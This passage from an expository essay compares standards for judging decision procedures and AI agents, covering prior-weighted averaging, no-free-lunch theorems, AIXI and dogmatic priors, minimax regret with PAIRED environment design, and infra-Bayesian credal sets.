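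EDT does $979,000 better than CDT on Newcomb's problem and $1,000 worse on the smoking lesion problem. If these are the only two problems, EDT has the higher average whenever the prior gives Newcomb's problem a weight above 1/980. Someone who expects to face 10,000 smoking lesion problems for every Newcomb problem should therefore prefer CDT.

Averaging also handles the endless series of patches that made every procedure inadmissible. Suppose the problems are the diagonal problems of all deterministic computer programs. Some finite list of them carries at least 99.9 percent of the total weight, however we spread it. A program that chooses correctly in every problem on that list can gain at most $1 on average from further patches, because the wrong box never costs more than $1,000. No program is strictly the best, but this one is close enough for most purposes.

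### The designer's prior and the agent's beliefs

The weights in B(π) come from whoever chooses the procedure, such as an AI's designer. The agent has its own probabilities, for example about whether box B is full, and maximising expected value under them needn't produce a high score. A CDT agent can know exactly how accurate the predictor is and still average only $11,000 in Newcomb's problem.

The difference is clearest in Counterfactual Mugging, where a designer would build an agent that pays, but an agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its $100. Like the designer, a UDT agent chooses its whole policy before it sees anything, but it uses its own prior. If that prior differs from the designer's, the agent may faithfully carry out a plan that the designer considers terrible.

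This conflict does not arise if the environment responds only to acts the agent has actually taken. Wyeth and Hutter note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that in such models, a policy that is optimal at the start stays optimal as observations come in, except after histories with probability zero.

Dai, who introduced UDT, has proposed using the designer's standard for decision theories in general. In the forum discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor, Dai doubted that defining a class of fair problems was useful, and suggested looking for the theory with the best trade-offs on the actual distribution of problems that we or our AIs can expect to face. Leong suspected that a theory that did well on Agent Simulates Predictor would do poorly on other problems. Dai replied that a "meta" theory could identify the kind of problem and apply whichever theory suited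 it.

That should work if the payoffs depend only on the act chosen. Whether it works for Agent Simulates Predictor is less clear, because the weak predictor would have to foresee what the entire meta-theory does, and the added complexity may make this harder. Leong also pointed out that defining fair classes had been productive, since one class led to CDT and another to TDT. Still, Dai's standard is more useful to a company about to release an agent, because the agent will also face unfair problems.

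A prior lets us rank any two procedures, even if each does better than the other on some problems. But whoever chooses the weights largely decides the ranking, as with the two priors for the coin. A procedure with a high average can also fail disastrously on a problem that has little weight. If we weight every problem equally to avoid choosing, the procedures often have the same average.

### No free lunch

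Suppose there are three sites in a row, each either wet or dry. An agent can dig at two of them and earns 1 for each wet site it finds. Two agents both start at site 1. If it is wet, the "follower" digs next door at site 2, and otherwise it moves away to site 3. The "contrarian" does the opposite. There are eight possible arrangements of the ground:

| Sites 1, 2 and 3 | Follower earns | Contrarian earns |
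|---|---|---|
| dry, dry, dry | 0 | 0 |
| dry, dry, wet | 1 | 0 |
| dry, wet, dry | 0 | 1 |
| dry, wet, wet | 1 | 1 |
| wet, dry, dry | 1 | 1 |
| wet, dry, wet | 1 | 2 |
| wet, wet, dry | 2 | 1 |
| wet, wet, wet | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The tie occurs because, whatever an agent has found so far, every site it hasn't dug is wet in half of the arrangements that fit its findings. Its next hole is therefore wet half the time, wherever it digs.

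Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove this for any finite set of points and any finite set of values. Let f be a function that gives each point a value, and let d be the sequence of values that a search algorithm finds at its first m distinct points. For any two algorithms a and b,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over every possible f. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that climbs towards high values does no better than one that climbs down, or than random search. Two algorithms can still differ in other ways, since one may win by a lot on a few functions and lose by a little on many.

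The tie usually disappears under other priors. Suppose site 1 is equally likely to be wet or dry, and each later site matches the one before it with probability 0.8. The follower then averages 1.06 and the contrarian 0.94. If that probability is 0.2 instead, the follower averages 0.76 and the contrarian 1.24. Wolpert and Macready write that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the prior.

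We therefore have to know what structure the real world has and choose an algorithm that exploits it. Knowing only that some structure exists isn't enough. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives a version of the theorem that averages over all possible priors instead of all functions, and all algorithms again perform equally well on average. Wolpert also stresses that the uniform prior is only a tool for comparing algorithms, and that the theorems don't recommend it.

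Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, if every function in a class is equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the points of any function in the class always produces another function in the class. The eight arrangements meet this condition. If we remove the two in which wet and dry alternate, the class no longer meets it, and the follower wins by 7 to 5. Igel and Toussaint think the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

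We may rely on a prior that we can't write down. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, trains several learning methods on the rest, and keeps the method that best predicts the part held back. Wolpert imagines a second researcher who keeps the method that predicts it *worst*. Averaged over all functions, the two do equally well on new cases. No scientist would choose the second approach, so scientists must share some assumption that favours the first, but Wolpert says nobody has yet managed to formalise it.

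### AIXI and the universal prior

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes a measure of an agent's ability to do well across all computable environments. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same positive weight in the prior. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe. This follows Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits equally well and gives 58.

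They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *universal machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. The *universal prior* gives ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν),

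where V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1.

AIXI is an agent that maximises this sum. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as a model of optimisation under uncertainty about the environment. AIXI starts with the universal prior, conditions it on each observation, and chooses the acts with the highest expected future reward. So it is a Bayes rule, and it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter intelligence almost by definition. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K(ν) for every environment.

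An agent with a high average can still fail on some problems. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. An intelligent player soon says yes every time, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the better choice given what the player knew.

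Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, argue that giving all functions equal probability puts nearly all the weight on functions with no pattern. If a computer program generated the function, they consider it more natural to treat programs alike by choosing their bits at random, which leads to the universal prior. They prove that under this prior some search algorithms outperform others if there are enough points to search, so the prior provides a free lunch.

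The advantage is limited because some simple functions are very hard to search. One example is a function that is 1 at a single point, the "needle", and 0 everywhere else. With a million points, specifying the needle's position takes only about 20 bits, so these functions have far more weight than patternless ones. But if all positions are equally likely, a probe that returns 0 rules out only the point probed, and every algorithm needs 500,000.5 probes on average. Everitt and colleagues prove that under the universal prior, the average number of probes needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of points for every algorithm. They add that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, so algorithms can still differ greatly in practice.

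Wolpert criticized a similar argument about learning for assuming a particular prior and then showing only that algorithms differ under that prior, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. His criticism seems right. The universal prior needs its own justification, and part of that justification depends on the choice of machine.

Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translator program of fixed length, so changing machines changes K(ν) by at most the length of a translator. But a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. When the agent only predicts a computable sequence of bits, a different machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for AIXI.

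### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, however silly. Let ξ be the mixture of all environments under an ordinary universal prior, and let ε be a small positive number. They define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". The new mixture is

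ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, since every computable environment has some weight. (The definition allows weights that add up to less than 1.)

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and has seen the history h. Both ν and ξ gave h the same probability, so by Bayes' rule the agent's probability for ν is

½ν(h) / [½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1+ε).

It was the same at the start, so the agent has learned nothing about whether hell exists. If it deviates now, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1+ε). If it continues with π, it expects the same reward as it would under ξ. As long as that expected reward is more than ε, following π is the only optimal choice.

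With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that deviating from π leads to hell, so it follows π as long as the reward it expects from π stays above about 1 percent of the maximum. It could discover its mistake only by deviating, which it never does. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI does the same and performs worse than random guessing.

Another construction, the *indifference prior*, makes every policy optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The new machine reads m random bits at the start of each program and uses one at each step to decide whether to swap the buttons before passing the agent's choice to the old machine. Both buttons then have the same probabilities of leading to each observation and reward, averaged over these bits, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on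 how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about Legg–Hutter intelligence:

- If we keep the measure and change AIXI's prior, AIXI can score as close as we like to the lowest possible score. Some computable policy comes close to the minimum, by memorising what a reward-minimising agent would do for long enough, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate it.
- If we keep AIXI and change the prior in the measure, AIXI can score at most ε while other policies score at least 1−ε. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first act leads to hell and any other first act earns 1 forever.
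- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores within ε of the maximum.

In the first conclusion, the agent and its designer have different priors. The agent makes no mistake by its own beliefs but is nearly the worst agent the designer could have built, judged by the designer's prior. The second conclusion uses the same kind of buddy environment that made every policy admissible, except that one such environment now has nearly all the weight.

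### Is there a natural machine?

One can defend AIXI by dismissing these priors. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines that define them unnatural. For the indifference prior, every program on the new machine is longer than m bits. The dogmatic prior rests on an extremely specific assumption about what happens to agents that disobey π, and nobody has evidence for it. A Bayesian standard lets us argue about how likely hell is, whereas admissibility treats hell as one more environment in the class.

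Turning this into a rule is harder. We might require that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short translators. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine for the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs a translator of at most 7 bits to imitate the original machine. In the other direction, the translator needs to contain little more than descriptions of the original machine, ε and π. If π is "always press left", its description is short. The rule would therefore exclude dogmas that are complicated to state but might allow simple ones. It also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

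In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine. He treated translation as a random walk, in which the probability of moving from one machine to another depends on the length of the translator, and looked for a distribution over machines that the walk leaves unchanged. Such a distribution would give the most weight to machines that the others can imitate easily, but none exists. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its optimality depends on the machine.

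This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a prior that requires no judgement about the world. It is less serious for a designer who already has reasons to expect some problems more than others, but that designer is no longer relying on the universal prior alone.

### How recent work states AIXI's optimality

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. It defines AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

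Genewein and colleagues also say that the universal prior is not arbitrary, since it follows from the principles of algorithmic information theory. That argument supports the preference for short programs better than it supports any particular machine. They acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. They suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. In effect, the data would then replace the choice of machine as the source of the prior. They also say that AIXI automatically handles the trade-off between exploring and using what it knows, but with a dogmatic prior AIXI may never explore.

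Another limitation is that AIXI considers only computable environments and is not computable itself, so its hypotheses can't include a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI with agents that consider themselves part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their observations. Their prior covers whole "universes", each containing the agent and its environment, and again gives simpler ones more weight. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it gets more weight. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, as EDT recommends, and cooperates with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma.

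Meulemans and colleagues show that these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself. This differs from defining optimality as the highest average score under a designer's prior. The proof requires a "grain of truth", which means that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in. To satisfy this condition, they use reflective oracles, idealised devices that can answer questions about programs which themselves consult the oracle. They suggest that the resulting agents could set a gold standard for learning among several agents. But a dogmatic agent also responds optimally to its own beliefs, so best response alone doesn't show that an agent's prior is good.

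Wyeth and Hutter make a more modest claim. They extend AIXI from rewards to a wide range of goals, and prove that an optimal policy exists if the goal is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy even in a known environment. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t. It has to press the button eventually to get any reward, but waiting one more step always earns more. Wyeth and Hutter also say that objective optimality is difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed across a vast range of environments.

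Wyeth and Hutter mainly study a gap in AIXI's beliefs. Some programs in its mixture eventually stop making predictions, so the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. Researchers usually interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it could equally represent ignorance about what happens next. The agent's beliefs would then form a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions representing a belief too vague for a single distribution. They evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set.

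The choice of interpretation can change which policy is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe act pays 1 at each step. A risky act pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of 1/2 that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 2^(−t). If the missing probability means death, always taking the safe act is worth 1 and always taking the risky act is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, it expects the smallest possible reward from then on, which is 1 per step in this environment. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 and becomes the better one. If a reward of 0 is possible and none is negative, the two interpretations give every policy the same value. They acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

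## Minimax and minimax regret: guard against the worst case

A designer may have no good reason to choose any particular weights for averaging over problems, or an opponent may pick the problem after studying the agent. In either case, we can judge a procedure by its guarantee, which is its payoff on the problem where it does worst. A security team uses this standard when it asks how much damage the cleverest attacker could do.

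### The game against nature

Wald treated a statistical problem as a game between two players. The statistician picks a rule, "nature" picks the state of the world, and the statistician incurs the risk. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Herbert Robbins objected that the statistician wants a low risk, but nature can hardly be said to want a high one. Robbins saw Bayes and minimax rules as extremes of optimism and pessimism, and expected most statisticians to fall somewhere in between. Wald said only that the minimax attitude was "perhaps not unreasonable".

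Minimax rules are nevertheless often Bayes rules. The *least favourable prior* is the one under which the lowest achievable average risk is highest, so a hostile opponent who had to choose a prior without seeing our rule would choose it. If a rule is Bayes for some prior, and its risk in every state is no higher than its average risk under that prior, then the rule is minimax and the prior is least favourable. The rule is minimax because any other rule has at least as high an average risk under that prior, and a rule's worst-case risk is never lower than its average. The minimax estimator for the coin meets this condition because its risk is the same for every coin.

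The least favourable prior doesn't always determine the minimax rule. In abramdemski's example with two worlds, act A has losses of 9 and 0, and act C has losses of 0 and 9. The least favourable prior gives each world a probability of 1/2. A, C and all their mixtures are Bayes rules for that prior, but only a fair coin toss between A and C is minimax.

With finitely many states and acts, the best guarantee equals the Bayes risk under the least favourable prior. The proof relies on mixing, so the equality can fail when there is a predictor. One example is the earlier problem in which an agent and its simulation must both go left in world 1, or both go right in world 2. Tossing a fair coin gives the best guarantee, $25, but isn't a Bayes rule for any prior.

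### From payoffs to regret

The statistician Leonard Savage considered minimax untenable when applied directly to payoffs. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines someone who is about to use a ladder that may be defective:

| | Payoff if defective | Payoff if sound | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Use this ladder | −10 | 1 | 9 |

The maximin choice is to buy a new one. Suppose a free test passes 95 percent of sound ladders and 5 percent of defective ones. Someone who trusts the test averages −1.45 if the ladder is defective, which is worse than the −1 from buying a new one. The maximin choice is therefore still to buy a new ladder, whatever the test shows, and this would be true even if only one defective ladder in a million passed.

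Savage's solution was to compare each act with the best act for the same state. If the ladder is defective, the best possible payoff is −1, so using it has a *regret* of 9. If it is sound, the best payoff is 1, so buying a new one has a regret of 2. Without the test, the lowest worst-case regret is 1.64, achieved by buying a new ladder with probability 9/11. Someone who follows the test has an expected regret of 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.10 if it is sound. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore means using the test, but also discarding about 15 percent of the ladders that pass.

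Savage takes another example from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann. A forecaster sees several tosses of a coin with unknown bias, then states a probability of heads on the next toss. The loss is the squared error. If the coin is fair, every forecast has an average loss of at least 1/4, and always saying 1/2 gives a loss of exactly 1/4 on every coin. The minimax forecast is therefore 1/2, whatever the earlier tosses were. Regret subtracts the part of the loss that no forecaster could avoid, and the minimax-regret forecast does use the earlier tosses.

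Minimax regret can still lead to strange choices. If we're offered an even-money bet, we may regret taking it and losing as much as refusing it when we would have won, so under minimax regret we should toss a coin. Savage's book, first published in 1954, uses the example of a bet that the combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Savage thought betting against this was obviously sound, and that nobody should toss a coin over it.

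Savage therefore defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb for cases where the worst regret is small. If a colleague recommends a different act on the basis of long experience, we can reply that we can lose at most a modest amount with our act, but might lose a fortune with theirs. Savage thought such cases were common because observations often require few resources compared with what is at stake. I find this defence convincing, but it depends on first calculating the worst regret and checking that it is small.

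### Milnor's axioms

No rule for choosing under complete ignorance satisfies a full list of plausible axioms. The usual source for this result is the 1954 version of *Games Against Nature*, which first appeared as Milnor (1951) and compares the rules by the axioms they satisfy.

Imagine a table of payoffs with a row for each act and a column for each state. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, includes these axioms:

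- *Symmetry*: the order of the rows and columns doesn't matter.
- *Strong domination*: the rule never recommends an act that pays less than another act in every state.
- *Column duplication*: adding a copy of a column doesn't change the recommendation.
- *Bonus invariance*: adding the same amount to every payoff in one column doesn't change the recommendation.
- *Row adjunction*: if we add a new act, the rule may recommend it, but may not switch from one old act to another.

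Giving every state equal weight violates column duplication, because a copied column counts twice. Maximin violates bonus invariance, and so does Leonid Hurwicz's compromise, which scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. Minimax regret satisfies both axioms but violates row adjunction.

We can show briefly why no rule can satisfy all five. Suppose a rule ranks the acts, and take row adjunction to mean that adding an act never changes how the others rank. An even-money bet pays 1 or −1, and refusing it pays 0 either way. If we add 1 to every payoff in the second column, betting pays 1 or 0 and refusing pays 0 or 1. These are equally good by symmetry, so by bonus invariance the rule must be indifferent about the original bet.

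Now let the bet be on a home win in a football match. By column duplication, we can split "no home win" into a draw and an away win, and the rule is still indifferent. By symmetry, it is also indifferent about even-money bets on a draw and on an away win. By bonus invariance, it doesn't matter which other bets the agent already holds, so the rule ranks making all three bets equally with making none. But exactly one bet wins and two lose, so making all three loses 1 for certain, which contradicts strong domination.

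Savage discusses a complaint by the statistician Herman Chernoff about the axiom that minimax regret breaks. It amounts to telling the butcher that we will have duck instead of chicken because there is also goose. For example, suppose the payoffs from three dishes depend on which of two states holds:

| Dish | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without goose | Largest regret with goose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
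| Chicken | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Duck | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Goose | 0 | 3 | | 7 |

If goose is unavailable and we have to pick one dish, minimax regret selects chicken. If goose is available, chicken could fall short by 3 in state 2, so minimax regret selects duck. Savage accepted that a rule like this can't be picking the "best" act, but added that a banquet committee might well compromise this way.

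A serious problem with ranking AI agents by regret is that the ranking depends on which procedures are in the comparison. Adding a foolish procedure that scores extremely well on one problem can reverse the order of two sensible ones, even if nobody would ever run the foolish one.

### When every policy has the same guarantee

Suppose an agent may face any computable environment with a total reward between 0 and 1. One of these environments gives zero reward at every step, whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has a worst-case total reward of 0, so all policies tie under maximin.

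Regret ignores this environment, because nobody could have done better there. But suppose the agent has k possible first acts, and consider k environments. In environment i, first act i leads to a reward of 1 forever, and every other first act leads to 0 forever. If a policy takes act i with probability pᵢ, its expected payoff in environment i is pᵢ, while the best possible payoff is 1. Its regret there is 1 − pᵢ. The k probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/k. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least

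1 − 1/k.

The lowest worst-case regret the agent can achieve is 0.5 with two acts and 0.99 with a hundred. A policy that always starts with the same act has a regret of 1, the maximum, so minimax regret at least requires the agent to randomise its first act. An environment can also require a password consisting of the first n acts. With two acts available at each step, there are 2ⁿ passwords, and the chance of guessing the right one quickly becomes negligible as n grows. If the agent is patient enough that the first n rewards hardly count, every policy has a worst-case regret close to 1.

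Diagonal problems have a similar effect. Suppose the class consists of Skalse's problems for every deterministic procedure. Each procedure chooses the wrong box in its own problem, which costs it $1,000, the most that a wrong choice can cost in any of these problems. All deterministic procedures therefore have the same worst-case regret. Maximin at least rules out any procedure that ever picks an empty opaque box, but it can't rank the rest, which all have a worst payoff of $1,000.

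A worst-case guarantee can therefore help us choose only if we restrict the class of environments, or apply the worst case within limited sets of beliefs instead of to every environment.

### When doing nothing is the safest policy

The standard can also produce useless recommendations when an agent has informative data and faces a much narrower class of problems. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies policy makers who adjust one or more instruments to bring outcomes close to their targets, but have only noisy estimates of each instrument's effects.

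Suppose a central bank wants to reduce both inflation and unemployment by 1 point, and can change only the interest rate. A change of size a reduces them by aθ₁ and aθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown. The loss is the sum of the squared misses:

(1 − aθ₁)² + (1 − aθ₂)².

If the bank does nothing, its loss is always 2. But if θ₂ = −θ₁, any progress on one target makes the other worse by the same amount, and the loss is 2 + 2a²θ₁². A bank that ever acts on its estimates therefore risks an expected loss above 2. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, doing nothing is the only minimax rule whenever there is more than one target. This holds however precise the estimates are, as long as they contain some noise.

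If there is also more than one instrument, doing nothing is the only minimax-regret rule too, so regret doesn't help here as it did with the ladder. This is because states in which the instruments are useless lie very close to states in which huge adjustments would hit every target, and the bank can't reliably tell them apart from the data. If it makes huge adjustments, it will do great damage in the first kind of state, and if it doesn't, it will have high regret in the second.

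Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer a cautious rule to doing nothing. The rule starts with the action the estimates suggest and scales it down according to how noisy they are. With one instrument and normally distributed noise, they calculate that its worst-case risk is at most 10.4 percent above that of doing nothing. As the estimates become more precise, its risk approaches the lowest achievable level. It is the Bayes rule for a prior that gives all possible effects equal weight, so they choose the rule by averaging over effects and then check its worst case. They conclude that worst-case risk or regret can't be the only criterion unless policy makers already know a lot about the effects.

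### Training agents on the problems they could have solved

Minimax regret looks better if some policy can do well throughout the class. Developers often train AI agents in simulated environments with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and must choose the settings. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) call automating this choice *unsupervised environment design*. They note that choosing settings uniformly at random corresponds to giving every state equal weight, and choosing those where the agent scores lowest corresponds to maximin. Their own method is based on minimax regret.

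They prove that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under three conditions:

- Every outcome is clearly a success or a failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of scores within either group.
- At least one policy succeeds in every environment where any policy can.

Call the gap C. The policy in the third condition always has a regret below C, because its outcome is always in the same group as the best possible outcome. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least C there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

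Neither of the other two rules has this property. Suppose one policy scores 0 in two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second, where no policy can succeed. Maximin selects the first policy to avoid the −1, giving up the only available success. Minimax regret selects the second policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

The example against equal weights has five environments, and any score of 75 or more counts as a success. Policy A scores 75 in all of them. Five other policies each score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the remaining four. They average 80, so equal weighting selects one of them even though it fails in one environment. A's largest regret is 25 and each of the others' is 100, so minimax regret selects A.

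The theorem doesn't hold if the agent can randomise between policies. An agent that picks one of the five risky policies at random has an expected score of 80 in every environment. Its largest regret is 20, so it ranks above A under minimax regret, although it fails a fifth of the time and A never fails. The third condition is also demanding, since it rules out the k environments with different winning first acts, because no policy can succeed in all of them.

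To put the idea into practice, Dennis and colleagues train three neural networks together in a method they call PAIRED. One designs mazes, and the other two try to solve them. The designer's reward is the score of one solver, the "antagonist", minus the score of the other, the "protagonist". This difference stands in for regret. An impossible maze gives the designer no reward, because both solvers fail. The best maze for the designer is often the easiest one that the protagonist can't yet solve, so the difficulty rises as the protagonist improves. By contrast, a designer trained on maximin can put the goal where no solver can reach it, so that every solver scores 0.

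Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on mazes that people had designed:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly the best of the three, but its agents still failed most of the time. The theorem linking PAIRED to minimax regret assumes that training reaches an equilibrium in which the designer and the antagonist together respond optimally to the protagonist, which may not happen.

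Even a perfect version could fail to favor the better of two agents. Suppose some mazes have two identical corridors, with the goal in one of them and enough time to explore only one. Any agent will fail at least half the time either when the goal is on the left or when it is on the right, so if success is worth 1, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Now compare two agents that both pick a corridor at random in these mazes. One solves every ordinary maze, while the other has only a 60 percent chance of solving each. The second agent's regret in an ordinary maze is 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so both agents have a worst-case regret of 0.5 and are equally good by this standard.

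### Letting nature choose the prior

In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) return to Wald's game and let nature choose a prior over environments while the agent chooses a policy. They score policies by regret because, if they used reward, nature could choose a prior under which all rewards are zero. A fixed policy has the same worst-case regret whether nature chooses a prior or a single environment, because the average regret under a prior can't exceed the regret in the worst environment, and nature can put all the weight on that environment.

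The game has a solution if there are finitely many environments, the number of steps is fixed, and the agent can randomise. The agent's minimax policy is then a best response to nature's worst-case prior. There may be several best responses, as with acts A and C, and the minimax policy may be a mixture of them.

In their first experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues searched a standard family of priors for the least favourable one in a game with two slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. The prior they found treated the machines identically, so the agent had no initial reason to prefer either. Its exact shape depended on the number of machines and on how much the agent cared about later rewards. A least favourable prior therefore doesn't give us a single prior to use for every problem.

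The second experiment used five sets of 16 small, randomly generated environments. In each set, the minimax policy had a lower worst-case regret than the policy that was optimal for equal weights. The definition nearly guarantees this result, since the minimax policy minimises worst-case regret.

The third experiment is more informative. Agents had 1,000 steps to learn about an environment with five states and two actions, from an infinite class of possible environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained an approximately minimax policy and compared it with policies trained for the uniform prior and for the worst-case prior they had found. They tested all three under six priors, one of which put all its weight on a standard test environment called Chain, and the minimax policy was the most robust overall. However, these environments are tiny, and the training method is not guaranteed to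 find the true minimax policy when the class is infinite.

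## Infra-Bayesianism: worst case within a hypothesis, average across hypotheses

A guarantee that covers every environment is usually too weak to be useful, while averaging over environments requires a probability for everything that might happen. Vanessa Kosoy, working with Alexander Appel, developed a compromise called *infra-Bayesianism* for AI alignment research. In this theory, a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, and uses a prior to average over the hypotheses.

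### When the true world isn't among the hypotheses

The strongest guarantees for Bayesian agents assume *realizability*, meaning that the prior gives some weight to the true environment. Under this assumption, the agent's forecasts of what will happen under its own policy become accurate in the long run, but without it they may never improve.

Brittany Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with the forecast (X+1)/(n+2), the general form of the estimator (X+1)/18. This is the probability of heads after X heads in n tosses, under a prior on which the tosses are independent and the coin's bias is fixed. If heads and tails alternate, the forecast settles near 1/2, which is tolerable. But the coin might instead give one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses, the forecast for heads is 6/9, and the next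 eight tosses are all tails. At the end of each later run, the forecast is again about 2/3 for the side that just came up, but the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side.

A richer prior would fix this example, but a prior that an agent can compute with is unlikely to include the real world, which contains the agent's own hardware and other agents at least as complex as it is. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy added that self-improving agents quickly run into the same problem, because an agent can't have a perfect model of itself.

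Two learners can also make each other's assumptions false. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it, so a player who uses that strategy can make the other's assumption false.

A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that learning something doesn't always require simulating it. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of people and returns either the size of the largest group who all know each other or the size of the largest group who are all strangers to each other. Both are hard to compute for big networks, but an agent can tell which function it faces by asking about a network in which everybody knows everybody. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived. It seems extremely unlikely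 that anybody could specify a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the universe.

### Credal sets

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, so it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The agent scores an act *a* by its lowest expected payoff over the credal set C,

score(a) = min over P in C of E_P[payoff of a],

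and picks the act with the highest score. Adding mixtures to a set never changes a score, because the expected payoff under a mixture can't be lower than under all of its components.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually value either bet on the first urn more than either bet on the second. No single probability explains this if people value bets by their expected payout, because the values of the two bets on each urn must then add up to $100.

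A credal set does explain it. Suppose the agent believes only that the probability of red in the second urn lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth 100 × 0.4 = $40, and a bet on black is worth 100 × (1 − 0.6) = $40. Either bet on the first urn is worth $50. If each bet on the second urn costs $45, the agent refuses both. But it would pay $45 to bet on a colour chosen by a fair coin toss, because that bet has an expected payout of $50 whatever the urn contains.

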